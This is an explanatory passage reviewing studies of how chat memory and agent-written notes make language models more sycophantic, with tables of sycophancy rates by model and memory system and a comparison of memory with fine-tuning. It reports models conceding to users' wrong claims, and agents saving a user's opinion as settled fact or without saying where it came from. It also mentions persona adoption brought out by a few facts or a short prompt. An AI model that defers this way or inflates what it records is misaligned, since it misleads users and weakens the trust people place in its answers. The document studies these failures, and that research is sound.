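Because invented users may not resemble real ones, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*). The students asked an average of 90 questions each. The researchers gave five models either a student's whole conversation or a short memory profile that a model had written from it, and compared the answers with those the models gave without any context.

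The test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose ten cases in which the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

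| Model | No context | With the conversation | With the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |

For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it was drawn from. The profile condensed the same evidence, but it also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which the conversation lacked. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user, but their design can't separate the two. They also built the profiles with a simple method from earlier research, because the companies' memory features aren't available through the API.

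Some of the increase in sycophancy has nothing to do with the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length, without personal details, raised it by 9 points in Gemini and 15 points in Llama.

### Notes that leave out the correction

Bensal and colleagues tested three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) with five models. For each of 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on morality, they had models write a conversation in which a user argues for a wrong answer. The tested model then answered the question under three conditions: with no context, with the full conversation, and with only the notes a memory system had made of it. The researchers counted how often an answer that was right with no context changed to the user's wrong one.

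| GPT-5.2 | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The effect on moral questions is large, and it can't be due only to the user's opinion, since the full conversation contains that too. Bensal and colleagues trace much of it to extraction, because a typical system saves the user's claims but omits the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate hardly changed even when the assistant had been openly critical, but it fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent when the user had conceded the point, because the system saved the concession along with the user's other statements.

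On moral questions, the full conversation led to more sycophancy when the researchers introduced it with the prompt for stored memories (21.4 per cent) than with a minimal prompt (12.6 per cent). This is consistent with the suspicion that the instruction to personalise inflated Jain and colleagues' results.

The same memory systems were about as good as the full conversation at helping models correct mistakes. In another set of conversations, the user was right about questions that the model had got wrong. Models using the memory systems corrected 72 to 87 per cent of their wrong answers on morality and 38 to 43 per cent on science and medicine, compared with 72 and 40 per cent for models given the full conversation. The margins of error are wide, presumably because the models got few questions wrong. Memory makes a model rely more on what the user said, which helps when the user is right,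 so it doesn't make the model worse in general.

A summary that covered both speakers reduced sycophancy. On moral questions, the rate was 12.8 per cent, compared with 41.0 per cent for Mem0's notes. The summary also did slightly better on a separate test of recalling facts. Bensal and colleagues warn that their summaries might get worse over a long history because they had no way to reconcile new information with old.

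### Agents that write their own notes

In all these tests, researchers or separate software supplied the memories. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied personal agents that decide for themselves what to write down. They ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user made a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then erased the conversation, kept any notes the agent had saved, and asked three neutral questions in a new session.

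In one task, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as a preference. Later, someone asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the client to catalogue everything they own.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 per cent of runs when the agent had saved it, and in 35.6 per cent when it hadn't. The second figure is above zero because a model can arrive at the same view from the question alone. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact. In 25 per cent, it omitted that the claim came from the user.

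The 32.5-point gap probably overstates the effect of saving. The agents chose what to save, and they saved most often when they had already gone along with the user. An agent that accepts a claim once may be inclined to accept it again, whether or not it saved a note. Among runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 points. Half of the underlying items also came from PersistBench, which selected for failures, so some of that selection remains in these results.

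In Hermes-Agent, Mao and colleagues also gave one model, MiniMax-M3, a strong instruction not to save claims. This reduced the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8 to 14.2 per cent, and failures in the later session from 35.3 to 29.3 per cent. Saving fewer claims can account for only about 2 of those 6 points, given how much more often the model failed when it had saved one. The notes it still saved were less likely to overstate the claim, which may explain part of the rest.

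Newer models failed much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 15.2 per cent with GPT-6 Sol. Across the latest models from four developers, the failure rate was 40.8 per cent with a saved claim and 16.8 per cent without one, compared with 75.9 and 47.3 per cent for their predecessors. The latest models are more likely to challenge a claim and less likely to save it, but a saved claim still more than doubles their failure rate.

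### More deference or a new character

These five studies show that memory makes models defer more to the user and mention personal details in the wrong places. None of them measured whether memory gives a model a new character, and a model can do both of these things while remaining the usual helpful assistant.

The nearest thing to evidence of a broader change is a set of tasks by Mao and colleagues in which the later questions were about a different subject from the claim. Answers still relied on the claim in 43.4 per cent of runs when the agent had saved it, and in 17.8 per cent when it hadn't. But the judge checked for that particular claim, and a change of character would also appear in answers unrelated to it, such as a reply to a harmful request.

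Ordinary memories may not have this effect, because most of them describe the user. A note that the user is a vegetarian from Leeds gives the model little evidence about its own character. The biographical facts that made models adopt Hitler's identity were much more direct evidence, because they were presented as answers the assistant had given about itself. Extracting memories also reduces hours of conversation to a few lines, which discards most of the evidence that may have built up for a persona.

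The lines that remain could still be enough to bring out a persona. A handful of facts brought out Hitler and a short system prompt brought out Voldemort, while the samples in PersistBench contained ten memories on average. If a user enjoys a role-play and the service saves "Likes the assistant to answer as Voldemort", every later chat could begin with something close to that prompt. These studies don't establish whether current services would save such a line or act on it in an unrelated chat.

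In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could let a service make notes from long emotional or hostile conversations, then open a new chat, ask about the model's identity and values, and make some harmful requests. A control group would get notes of the same length from dull conversations. If only the first group's answers changed on subjects that the notes didn't mention, memory would have carried a character forward.

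### Memory compared with a weight change

Memory lies somewhere between an ordinary prompt and fine-tuning, and its position depends on what one compares.

| | Ordinary context | Stored memory | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | One conversation | Until the user or the service changes it | Until the company replaces the weights |
| Whom it affects | One user | Usually one user | Everyone who uses those weights |
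| Who can read it | Anyone who can see the text | The company, and the user at least in part | Nobody directly |
| How to remove it | Start a new chat | Delete the note and its sources | Restore the old weights or train again |

Memory comes closest to fine-tuning in how long it lasts, and it can outlast a change of model. A fine-tuned model's habits belong to one set of weights, but a new model can read the same stored notes when a company moves its users to it, and users can now take their notes to a competitor. Claims that one model accepted too easily could therefore reach a model that would have challenged them in conversation.

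Fine-tuning and stored memory differ most clearly in how many people they affect. One fine-tuning run can change a model for millions of people, while a user's notes normally affect only that user. If memory did bring out an unchecked character, it would do so for one person at a time, and the character could differ from person to person. This limits the harm from any single set of notes, but it also means that a company can't find every problem by testing one shared model with an empty memory.

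A note is also far easier to read than a weight change. Someone who opens Claude's topic files can see a false statement and correct it, but nobody can find the corresponding statement in a table of 16.8 million numbers. Still, a note's effect isn't always clear from its text. "Believes decluttering is harmful" looks innocuous on a settings page, and the reader would have to guess that it could alter advice to a client months later. ChatGPT's summary is also incomplete, so users can't check everything the model might draw on.

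Deleting a stored memory is simple in principle, because the weights haven't changed and removing the text removes its influence. (A company can undo a LoRA almost as easily if it has kept the original weights, but it can't remove one learned fact and leave the rest untouched.) In practice, the same fact may remain in an old chat, a file or an email, and the service may pick it up again from there.

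Text in memory can also change a model's weights if the provider trains on it. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. Deleting a saved memory afterwards would not undo what a model had already learned from it.
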